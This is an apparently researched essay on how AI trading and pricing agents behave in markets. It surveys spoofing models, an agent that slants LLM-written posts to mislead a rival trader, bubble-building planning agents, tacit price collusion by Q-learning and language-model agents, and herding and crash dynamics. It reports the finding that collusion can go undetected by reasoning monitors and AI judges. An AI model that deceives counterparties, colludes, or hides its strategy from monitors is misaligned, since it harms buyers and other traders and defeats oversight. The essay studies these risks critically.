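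For spoofing, the researchers used value iteration, an algorithm that starts with the complete rules of the grid and computes the best action for each square. Despite the title, then, nothing in this model learned by trial and error. The result shows what a perfect learner would end up doing, but not whether a real learner would end up doing the same. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a grid on which manipulation could emerge, and that manipulation might not be optimal on other grids.

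A separate simulation used closing prices of two American share indexes over 92-day periods. Buying and holding earned 5.83% on average, honest active trading 6.85% and spoofing 7.68%. This adds little, because spoofing came out ahead through growth that the simulation itself credited to manipulative actions. The paper is best read as a proof that a profit maximiser will deceive when deception is cheap and works. It does not measure how often real markets meet those conditions.

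### An agent that posts on social media

Other researchers have let agents discover such tactics for themselves. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) cites his 2022 experiment, part of a study on teaching agents not to spoof. A reinforcement learning agent in that experiment learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy in a simulated market where other traders read the order book. The 2025 paper adds a language model and a social media feed for a learning agent to use.

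The agent outputs two numbers. The first sets how many shares to buy or sell. The second runs from −1 to 1, and the program translates it into a phrase such as "extremely negative". A small language model then receives recent orders and an instruction to write a post about the share in that mood. The agent's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. Byrd gave it no other direction and no information about what either number did.

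The agent's potential victim is a simple trader that bets the price will move the way posts in the feed lean. About once a minute, this trader samples recent posts, and a second language model labels each one positive, neutral or negative. A language model wrote most of the feed's posts in advance from real order data. Byrd kept the whole feed offline to avoid committing securities fraud by accident. The market replays every Nasdaq order in eight shares and one index fund over five days, and both traders' orders go into the same order book.

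When the agent could trade but not post, it made an average of about $533 a day per security. When its posts reached the other trader, it made about $803, or 50% more, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. This comes close to the counterfactual test, because the agent's mood setting can affect the other trader only when its posts get through. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to slant its posts so that the other trader would move prices in its favour.

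The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the 50% figure suggests. The other trader's average loss grew only from about $17 to about $20, while the agent gained an extra $270, so nearly all of the gain must have come from trading against the replayed historical orders, or from luck. Profits also varied widely between runs. For Apple, the average rose from $570 to $893, but the standard deviation was around $1,700 in both conditions. Assuming the 180 runs in each condition are independent, chance alone would produce an overall difference this large about one time in six. Byrd also measured these profits on the same data that the agent had trained on.

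Even so, the design illustrates a deception that an investigator could easily miss. The language model writes a gloomy post because its prompt specifies a gloomy mood, and it has no information about the agent's holdings. The trading network has that information but no representation of posts or readers. Someone who read every prompt and post would find an analyst persona with strong moods, but no plan to mislead anybody. To detect the deception, they would have to compare the mood settings with the trades, or disconnect the feed and retrain the agent.

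The posts also contained plain errors. One included a false claim that traders had unloaded 10,000 Apple shares within minutes, along with an accusation of a "pump and dump" (talking up a share in order to sell it). The false figure and the slant are different kinds of harm. If Byrd is right, the agent chose the slant as a means of influencing the other trader. The false figure was the language model's mistake, and it would have made such mistakes whether or not they were profitable. A more accurate language model would remove the false figures but leave the slant, which would probably make the posts more convincing.

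### Planning agents that build a bubble

In these examples, one agent deceives other traders by itself. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied agents that do something similar together. An agent that uses basic Q-learning reacts to what has been profitable in the past. The economists added a planning component, which lets an agent anticipate how its current actions will change the market later.

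In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes a market with three important groups. The AI agents are a few large speculators with good information about what an asset is worth. Trend followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against prices that look wrong, but have limited means to do so.

A made-up example shows where the profit comes from. Two agents trade a stock worth $10.00 a share. Every 1,000 shares that anyone buys raise the price by one cent, and every 1,000 that anyone sells lower it by one cent. Trend followers buy 1,000 shares for every cent the agents raise the price, and sell them once it starts to fall. The agents buy 10,000 shares each.

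| Step | Shares | Price moves from | to | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents buy | 20,000 | $10.00 | $10.20 | $10.10 |
| Trend followers buy | 20,000 | $10.20 | $10.40 | $10.30 |
| The agents sell | 20,000 | $10.40 | $10.20 | $10.30 |
| Trend followers sell | 20,000 | $10.20 | $10.00 | $10.10 |

The two agents make 20 cents a share, or $2,000 each, and the trend followers lose the combined $4,000. Without trend followers, the agents would sell at the same average price they had paid and earn nothing. An agent that tried this alone with 10,000 shares would make only $1,000, because the smaller price rise would attract fewer followers.

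However, working together is difficult even when both agents would gain from it. When the price reaches $10.40, whichever agent sells first makes $2,500 and leaves the other with $1,500. Each therefore has a reason to break the plan just when it is about to pay off, a problem that Dou calls time inconsistency. The other agent can also do little about an early defection, because if one agent sells so soon that no bubble forms, there is no bubble profit to take away.

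In the simulations, agents got past both problems without exchanging messages. They learned to change how they trade after certain price movements, which made breaking the plan costly. In a typical path that Goldstein shows, the asset's true value rises, the agents push the price well above it, and then they unwind their positions until price and value meet again. They take money from trend followers on the way up and on the way down. Agents without the planning component did not behave like this. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) calls the reversal "crash-like". The agents can also run the scheme in the other direction by driving the price below value first.

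The result depends on who else is in the market. According to Dou, the agents settle on these destabilising strategies when trend following is strong. In the made-up example, halving the followers' response halves the agents' profit. Arbitrageurs with plenty of money would sell as soon as the price passed $10.00, so the price would rise too little to attract many followers.

Deception is less obvious here than in spoofing, because the agents pay for every share they buy and cancel nothing. Trend followers choose to treat a rising price as good news, and a speculator who really has good news also draws them in by buying. Applying the counterfactual test to the amount an agent buys can separate the agents from such a speculator. Suppose the share's true value has risen to $10.10. An informed trader with no followers would still buy while the price was below that. Buying at $10.15 makes sense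 only for a trader who expects somebody else to pay more, so that part of the purchase depends on the followers' mistake. In a live market, though, nobody knows the true value to within a few cents, and an honest speculator who bought at $10.15 could have been too optimistic.

### Flo, an agent that profits from instability

Hall (2024) takes the idea further with a thought experiment in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech Hall gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to financial stability. Hall contrasts two imaginary trading agents built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and profits when prices move towards those values. "Flo" studies other traders, including the limits and rules that force them to buy or sell, and profits by predicting what they will do.

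A sudden crisis hurts Val, whose estimates no longer fit the market. Flo may profit from it, because traders under pressure are easier to predict. If Flo learns in training that instability is profitable, Hall sees no reason why it would only wait for shocks, since it would also have an incentive to make them bigger.

Suppose a fund has to sell 10,000 shares if the price falls to $9.50, and 1,000 shares still move the price by one cent. Bad news has already taken the price down to $9.55. Flo borrows 5,000 shares, the most its limits allow, and sells them for an average of $9.525, which pushes the price to $9.50. The fund's forced sale takes it down to $9.40. Flo then buys back its 5,000 shares for an average of $9.425 and makes $500. Flo would have made nothing if the fund had not sold, so the forced sale is the means by which it profits. An agent that sold its own shares because of the bad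 news might trigger the same forced sale, but it would have sold even if the fund never had to.

On a calm day with the price at $10.00, Flo cannot get it anywhere near $9.50, so the tactic never appears. Hall argues more generally that the incentive could stay hidden on any normal day and emerge only when a shock hits. Months of good behaviour would then be no evidence that the incentive is absent, because the agent would have had no opportunity to behave badly.

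The whole committee expressed a similar concern in April 2025. In its report, quoted in Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, the committee warned that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. This goes a little further than amplifying a shock that has already arrived.

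Hall said that the speech described a possible future, not anything then visible in markets. Human traders already have Flo's incentive, which is partly why rules against market abuse exist. Crises are rare, so an agent that learns only from live trading would see very few and could hardly work out which of its actions made them worse. A developer might remove that obstacle without meaning any harm, by training the agent on thousands of simulated crises so that it can survive a real one.

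The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji come closest to being evidence for Flo. Their agents produced both the bubble and its collapse rather than waiting for a crisis. But they could do this only when trend following was strong, and they exploited traders with a predictable habit. Flo would need to find other traders' weak points in a much more varied market.

### Whether simulated markets are too simple

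Agents learned these tactics in toy markets, so the results may not carry over to real ones. Goldstein replies that AI experiments suffer less from this problem than experiments on people, because people may act differently when they know they are in a laboratory, whereas an algorithm cannot detect the difference. That is true of a Q-learning table, though perhaps not of a language model, which can pick up clues about where it is. But even an algorithm that cannot detect the difference may learn other tactics in a real market, because what it learns depends on how the market responds, and a real market may respond differently from a toy one.

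Byrd tries to answer the objection by using real order data. This makes the order book realistic at the start of each run, but the people who placed the replayed orders never saw the agent's trades. In a live market, some of them would have cancelled their orders or changed their prices. The agent's victim also never learns, and Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that can learn to ignore the feed once the posts become too misleading.

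Manipulation would be harder if its victims learned from it. In the share example, the false order stops being profitable once it fools people less than one time in five. But if agents then stopped placing false orders, traders would come to believe large orders again, and the tactic would become profitable again. The likely result is a market where manipulation continues but barely makes money, and where traders have good reason to distrust honest orders.

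A more complicated market also makes learning harder. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) put AI traders in a market calibrated to have realistic price impact and realistically predictable returns, and compared them with a benchmark based on exact knowledge of how the market worked. The AI traders behaved as the benchmark did, but under some conditions not to the same degree. Gufler and colleagues were not looking for manipulation, but their traders had to infer hidden demand from prices and allow for their own effect on the market, and a manipulator needs both skills.

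False orders fool real traders. This assumption matters most for spoofing, and it also has the best support outside the laboratory. People spoofed before any of these agents existed, and the United States banned the practice in 2010.

An agent may not find the tactic before the search becomes too expensive, since every failed attempt in a live market costs money. A firm can avoid that cost by training its agent in a simulator first. If the simulator only replays old orders, a false order never moves anyone's price, so the agent loses $4 on average and learns not to place false orders. If the firm adds simulated traders who react to the order book, perhaps to make the training more realistic, the agent can learn to spoof before it places any real orders.

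## How separate agents come to keep prices high

Sellers can keep prices high without misleading anyone, whereas a spoofer profits only if other traders misread the order book. Buyers know what they are paying, but they pay too much because no seller finds it worthwhile to undercut the others. In simulations, AI agents have learned to price this way without exchanging messages. Economists disagree about how often this would happen in real markets and whether it should always be called collusion.

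### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. When both charge a high price, each earns 6 a day. A station that undercuts the other takes most of the customers and earns 10 that day. The next day the other station cuts its price too, and from then on each earns 2.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor γ, here the weight on the next day's profit. The two choices are worth:

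Keep the high price: 6 + 6γ + 6γ² + … = 6/(1−γ)

Undercut: 10 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 10 + 2γ/(1−γ)

Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that the high price is at least as good when 6 ≥ 10(1−γ) + 2γ, that is, when γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the high price is worth 60 and undercutting is worth 28. At γ = 0.3, the high price is worth 8.6 and undercutting is worth 10.9.

Neither station has to promise or threaten anything, as long as each expects the other to respond. The price war does not have to last forever either. A station that undercuts gains 4 on the first day and loses 4 on each low-price day that follows. One low-price day is too few to deter undercutting, because a loss tomorrow counts for less than a gain today. Two days are enough if γ is at least 0.62, and five are enough if it is at least 0.51.

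Pricing software can make undercutting even less attractive. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that a price cut earns less the faster a rival detects and matches it. If the other station responds at noon instead of the next morning, the undercutter earns about 5 before noon and 1 afterwards, which is no better than the 6 it gave up.

Economists often measure the result with an index:

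(profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

The joint maximum is what the stations would earn if one owner set both prices. Here the competitive profit is 2 and the joint maximum is 6, so a station that earns 5 scores (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. The index measures what sellers gain, not what buyers lose, so if both stations raised their prices from the joint-maximum level, the index would fall even though buyers would be worse off. It also doesn't explain why prices are high, since two managers who had never thought of cutting their prices could score 1.

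### Agents that learn to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses "collusion" only for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments. It reports the first experiment to show clearly that pricing agents can learn such a scheme by themselves.

Two Q-learning agents set prices for two sellers of similar products. Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a single owner of both sellers would have charged about $1.92. The agents chose from 15 prices covering slightly more than that range. Each saw only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 entries, one for each price in each state. Both agents chose at random at first and explored less over time. A session normally ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

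Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The average index ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9. They then examined one combination in detail, where the average was 0.85.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period, then let both agents return to their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and the first agent kept its price low too. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In sessions where both agents had settled on $1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54, still above the competitive price. In more than 95% of cases, the initial cut lost money for the agent forced to make it.

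When the researchers forced only a small price cut, both agents went even lower in the next period before their prices recovered. Punishment would easily explain this further drop, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

The researchers also trained agents for which punishment could not work. Agents with no memory could not respond to a price cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Agents with a discount factor of 0.35 cared too little about the future for punishment to deter them, and their index fell to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could be due to the short list of available prices, which left out the exact competitive price.

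These experiments come close to the counterfactual test for intent. The agents charge high prices because this keeps their rivals' prices high, and they stop when their prices no longer have that effect. Keeping rivals' prices high is therefore a means to profit, and that profit is money buyers would otherwise have kept.

Collusion weakened as the market became more complicated, but it didn't disappear. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When one seller entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.6, and a sizeable share of price cuts became profitable.

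The most practical objection is that the agents learned very slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle with mid-range settings. That is 19 months for a seller that changes its price every minute and 97 years for one that changes it every hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its agent in a simulator first. But when they paired trained agents with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each agent had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The index recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level. Retraining could still take years for a shop, but some financial markets have millions of interactions in a few days.

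Another objection is that both sellers used the same kind of algorithm, usually with the same settings. Coordination may be easier between two copies of a program than between products from different suppliers. Calvano and colleagues accept that this needs more research.

Sceptics also suspect that some agents charge high prices only because they never discovered that a lower price would earn more. In an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, agents that chose how much to produce held back output, which raised prices. Agents without memory held back even more, although they could not punish rivals. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later found that the design of the learning algorithm affects how far prices rise. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that the difference comes from how the algorithms explore, and that agents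 that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

The 2020 results support the view that the agents in that study kept prices high through a punishment scheme, not because they had failed to learn. In the most closely studied combination of settings, both agents were making the best possible response to each other in about half the sessions, and on average an agent could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a better strategy. But this doesn't settle the matter for agents of other designs, and someone who sees only the prices cannot tell a punishment scheme from a failure to learn.

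### Two reasons to trade less

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found both kinds of high profit in a simulated financial market. Their agents are speculators who learn early what an asset is worth, and who can all earn more by trading less on that knowledge.

For example, suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $10.30. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by one cent. If each buys 10,000 shares, the price rises to $10.20 and each makes 10 cents a share, or $1,000. If each buys only 7,500, the price stops at $10.15 and each makes 15 cents a share, or $1,125. But if one buys 10,000 and the other buys 7,500, the first makes $1,250 and the second $937.50. Each speculator is therefore tempted to abandon restraint, like the petrol stations. Buying less also leaves the price further from $10.30, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is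 worth.

The simulated market also contained noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Goldstein reports that the agents earned collusive profits when there was little noise trading and when there was a lot, but not in between.

When there was little noise, the agents learned that trading aggressively would push the price past a threshold, after which the others would trade aggressively too. They gave up immediate profit to avoid this. The scheme presumably fails at moderate noise because the agents can no longer tell from the price whether a rival has traded aggressively.

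When there was a lot of noise, the agents held back because of biased learning. They dropped aggressive strategies after a run of bad luck, like the spoofing agent that gives up after one costly accident. A run of good luck biases an agent less, because it keeps using the strategy until its estimate comes back down. The agents all end up too cautious, and as a result they all earn more. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity" and the threshold scheme "artificial intelligence".

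The counterfactual test distinguishes agents that trade cautiously to avoid punishment from agents that do so because their learning is biased. An investigator could retrain the agents in a market where nobody responds to aggressive trading. The agents that had been avoiding punishment would trade more, which would show that their rivals' restraint was a means to profit. The agents with biased learning would probably stay cautious, because their caution never depended on how others responded. Their high profit is a lucky result of faulty learning, and is neither a means to anything else nor the cause of their caution.

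The remedies may also be opposite. Longer and more careful training should teach an overcautious agent that aggressive trading is profitable, but it could make agents better at colluding if they use punishment. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the index tended to be highest when agents explored a lot and revised their estimates slowly.

### Language models that set prices

A language model is trained before it enters the market, so it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 in the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, they gave the model up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. They told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or tell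 it that its rival was an AI.

"Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" compares pricing agents under two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. The first prompt included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were much higher under the first. There, profits came close to the most the sellers could earn jointly, and prices sometimes exceeded the level that would maximize those joint profits.

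A merchant could write either prompt in good faith. The reminder about lower prices gave GPT-4 no new information, since agents without it made the same point when the researchers asked them. A merchant who asked GPT-4 whether it would collude with other sellers might also be reassured. When the researchers asked, it answered no and explained that such conduct is illegal in many places.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether the model's written plans affected its prices. They went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Concern about price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, but each change was only about 5% of the gap between cost and the price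 that would maximize the sellers' joint profit.

The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker than the evidence for Q-learning agents. When the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower under the first prompt and about 0.2 cents lower under the second. When the researchers paired the two prompts, the agent with the reminder about lower prices charged less and earned more than its rival. The rival lowered its prices compared with runs against a copy of itself, but not enough to remove that advantage. Some of the high prices may therefore reflect a reluctance to compete that a rival that charges less could exploit.

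Newer models have also kept prices high. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was $1.79. They also mention a follow-up study that found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, tested a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and it kept no separate notes. The researchers started it near the competitive price, so the high prices it later set were not the result of a high starting point. They ran each version 20 times. The table compares the results. Its index values for the GPT models are calculated from the profits that Fish and colleagues report.

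| Model and instructions | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profit | $1.79 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek model, told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek model, also told to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek model, also given a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |
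| Joint-maximum benchmark | $1.92 | 1 |

Telling the small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion made it charge more than a cartel would, so buyers paid more even though the index fell. *Position* describes this as the model becoming less rational, and reports that similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4. The DeepSeek model is therefore not a reliable guide to what stronger models do. The result also suggests that its default price may be partly a mistake rather than a strategy. *Position* treats any profit above the competitive level as a sign of collusion, whereas Calvano and colleagues would ask what happens after a price cut.

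Its other main finding is that a model can collude without showing it in its written reasoning. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to push it towards competition or collusion, the index moved from 0.01 to 0.78, but another copy of the model rated the reasoning about equally likely to be collusive throughout. Seven different AI judges also failed to detect the change. This doesn't contradict Fish and colleagues, because a written plan can influence a price without revealing everything else that influences it. The researchers imposed the change from outside, so the experiment doesn't show that collusion is usually absent from the reasoning.

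Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), where they chose how much of several products to sell. In another simulation, Vending-Bench, agents that could message each other did so to collude, so experiments that allow no messages may understate the risk.

### German petrol stations

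Better forecasts can break collusion as well as support it, so economic theory does not settle what pricing software will do in a real market. Suppose γ is 0.6 in the petrol station example. A station that undercuts gains 4 but loses 6 in later profits, so it keeps its price high. If its software predicts a holiday that will double the day's profits, undercutting gains 8, which is more than the 6 it loses later. The economists Miklós-Thal and Tucker have made a similar argument.

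Most of the field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database and where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report that about 20% of stations met this test and that most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

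Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a well-managed station might both buy the software and earn higher margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for whether its headquarters was encouraging adoption. Headquarters can make the software cheaper for a station, but its decision to do so should not depend on how well any one station is managed. This reasoning fails if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy at the same time.

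Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. If better forecasts explained the increase, margins should have risen at those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. For two-station markets, the estimated increase was 28% in an early working paper by Assad and 38% in a later draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021). Every version found a substantial increase when both stations adopted and none when only one did.

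The 2021 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This is roughly what one would expect if the software had learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

The German evidence does not prove that the programs learned to collude, because the researchers never saw the software. An agent that changed its price every ten minutes would make about 53,000 decisions in a year, a small fraction of the 850,000 periods that the simulated Q-learning agents needed. If the German programs learned to collude in that time, they must have learned much faster or started with a lot of training. Alternatively, a developer may have written a rule to match price cuts, or managers may have taken a year to trust the software's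 recommendations. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

The data also don't show whether competing stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two rivals used it, a single developer's design choices may have shaped both their prices, and the higher margins would be poor evidence that independently designed agents learn to collude.

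## Crashes that no single agent causes

Agents that keep prices high gain from doing so, but in many crashes the agents that drive the price down would have done better if it had held. Each one sells to protect its owner, and their combined sales cause the harm.

Suppose ten agents hold the same share, and each sells if the price falls by a set amount. Bad news lowers the price by 1%, and each agent's sale lowers it by another 0.5% of the starting price. If all ten agents sell at a 1% fall, the total fall is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6%. If their thresholds are instead 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10%, the first agent's sale takes the fall to 1.5%, and the selling stops there because the next agent sells only at 2%.

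As with the pension fund's sale, the extra fall is a side effect, because each agent would sell even if its sale didn't move the price. When all ten sell at once, they receive an average of 3.5% less than the starting price, although the news justified a fall of only 1%. None of the agents has misled anyone, and each has done what its owner wanted.

Different thresholds help only if the gaps between them are wider than the price drop caused by one sale. With thresholds of 1%, 1.5%, 2% and so on up to 5.5%, each sale sets off the next, and the fall reaches 6% again.

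### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Computer programs did much of the trading, mostly by following rules that people had written. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the American securities and futures regulators, traced the crash to a fund company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company sold them to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned.

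At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the company started a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, which used human traders and programs that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

The volume target was dangerous because high trading volume does not mean there are many willing buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program with a 9% target sells 900 in the next. If fast traders start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume jumps to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers who want to keep them have arrived.

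Something like this happened, according to the joint report. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, at first bought many of the contracts. At about 2:41 they began to sell, and the price fell by 3% in four minutes. Few other buyers were left, so these firms traded largely with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Meanwhile, the fund company's program sold faster because volume had risen. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

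The fall had already spread to individual shares, and many programs stopped trading them. Some shares in large companies briefly sold for a penny. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points within 15 minutes and ended the day down 347.

On this account, the crash required both the large sale and the other firms' reaction to it. Without the burst of trading among the fast firms, the program would have sold more slowly. The fund company wanted protection and the fast firms wanted to get rid of contracts that were losing value, and neither aim required prices to collapse.

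Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the explanation did not convince everyone involved in trading. Press reports identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm said it was one of possibly 250 trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The number of other traders is a weak defence for a firm with such a large order. The finance professor James Angel told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a case of sloppy order execution", a charge of carelessness that doesn't require intent to cause a crash.

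In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing and alleged that it had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered. If they did matter, the crash resulted from both one trader's deliberate deception and the side effects of many other people's trades.

### Why agents might act alike

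A more capable agent than the fund company's crude program would presumably notice that the price was collapsing, but capable agents could still become too similar to one another. Hall explores this with Val, the imaginary agent that trades on its estimates of what assets are worth. Val can take in more data than human traders and adjust prices faster, so investors move their money from people to Val. Once firms agree on the best way to build such an agent, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one.

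The market then loses people whose views differ, including people who are often wrong. Even they can be useful in a crisis, because somebody who reads the news differently may buy when everyone else is selling. Hall also expects firms to borrow more as competition reduces the profit on each trade, which makes any shared mistake more expensive. Hall compares this to LTCM, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel laureates, which nearly collapsed in 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

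Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could turn a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Researchers have caused a similar error in an image classifier, which mistook a panda for a gibbon after they changed the picture too slightly for people to notice. If many firms used nearly the same neural network for trading, they might all receive the wrong signal together.

Hall presents this as an intuition and accepts that agents with different data, settings and time horizons could be as varied as people. AI might even make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later. But agents that disagree about what a share is worth can sell at the same time if their firms use similar stop-loss rules, which require a sale once losses reach a limit.

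### Experiments on herding and withdrawals

Economists often use "herding" to mean that people ignore what they know and copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models for this at the Federal Reserve by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each of eight traders receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can buy, sell or do nothing. They also see the earlier trades and the current price, which starts at 50 and changes as they trade. After most of the others have bought, a trader who would buy regardless of the signal is herding.

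Hansen and Lee used four models, all now several generations old. In one version of the experiment, the models acted fully in line with their signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another, where the price responded more slowly to trades, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models did not herd in either version.

This was partly a mistake, because in the second version herding would have been the more profitable choice in over a third of decisions. The models often ignored what earlier trades revealed and valued the asset using their own signal alone, at 70 if it was good and 30 if it was bad. One agent with a bad signal was willing to buy at 15.52 because it thought the asset was worth 30, although it was worth about 7 given the information already in the price.

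After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version. A firm that wants its agents to make money would also try to make them herd when herding is optimal, so the low rate of herding may not last once firms adapt the models for trading.

The models could also make identical mistakes without copying each other. The original experiment used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision the wrong way round, although the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

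Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a case in which one investor's decision directly affects the others. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can choose between taking out 1 now and staying until later. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal costs the people who stay. If W investors withdraw, each investor who stays gets

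2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

The strength of the fund's investments, θ, ranges from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do, so it is best to do what the others do. Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77.

Q-learning investors trained over 500,000 rounds all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then added a risk of default without changing the average payoff. Investors who stayed received the fund's full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. With this risk, the Q-learning investors withdrew when θ was below about 0.85, even at values where staying would have earned them more on average whatever the others did.

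The cause is the kind of biased learning that made some simulated speculators too cautious. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts an investor's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row would reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 1.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.94, less than the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance of five in a row is 1 in 3,125, but such a run is likely at some point over thousands of rounds. The investor then withdraws and seldom tests the estimate again. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so many investors become more cautious at the same time.

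Language-model investors did not have this problem. Anand and colleagues used 30 runs of DeepSeek's R1 model, which calculated average payoffs and behaved almost the same with and without default risk. However, when the best choice depended on what other investors did, identical prompts led to different decisions because the model's predictions about the other investors varied between runs.

Giving each AI investor slightly different information about θ made the group more predictable. The investors now assumed that everyone would withdraw below some cut-off, much as economic theory predicts. Each investor reasoned soundly, but at θ = 0.55, 16 of the 30 still withdrew from a fund that would have paid all of them more if they had stayed.

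### Selling rules in AI-managed portfolios

These experiments leave out the automatic selling rules that drive the threshold example. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market built around these rules. Agents manage portfolios of 20 large American shares for many clients, and the underlying price movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. About 30% of agents halve their holdings after a client's portfolio falls 15% from its peak.

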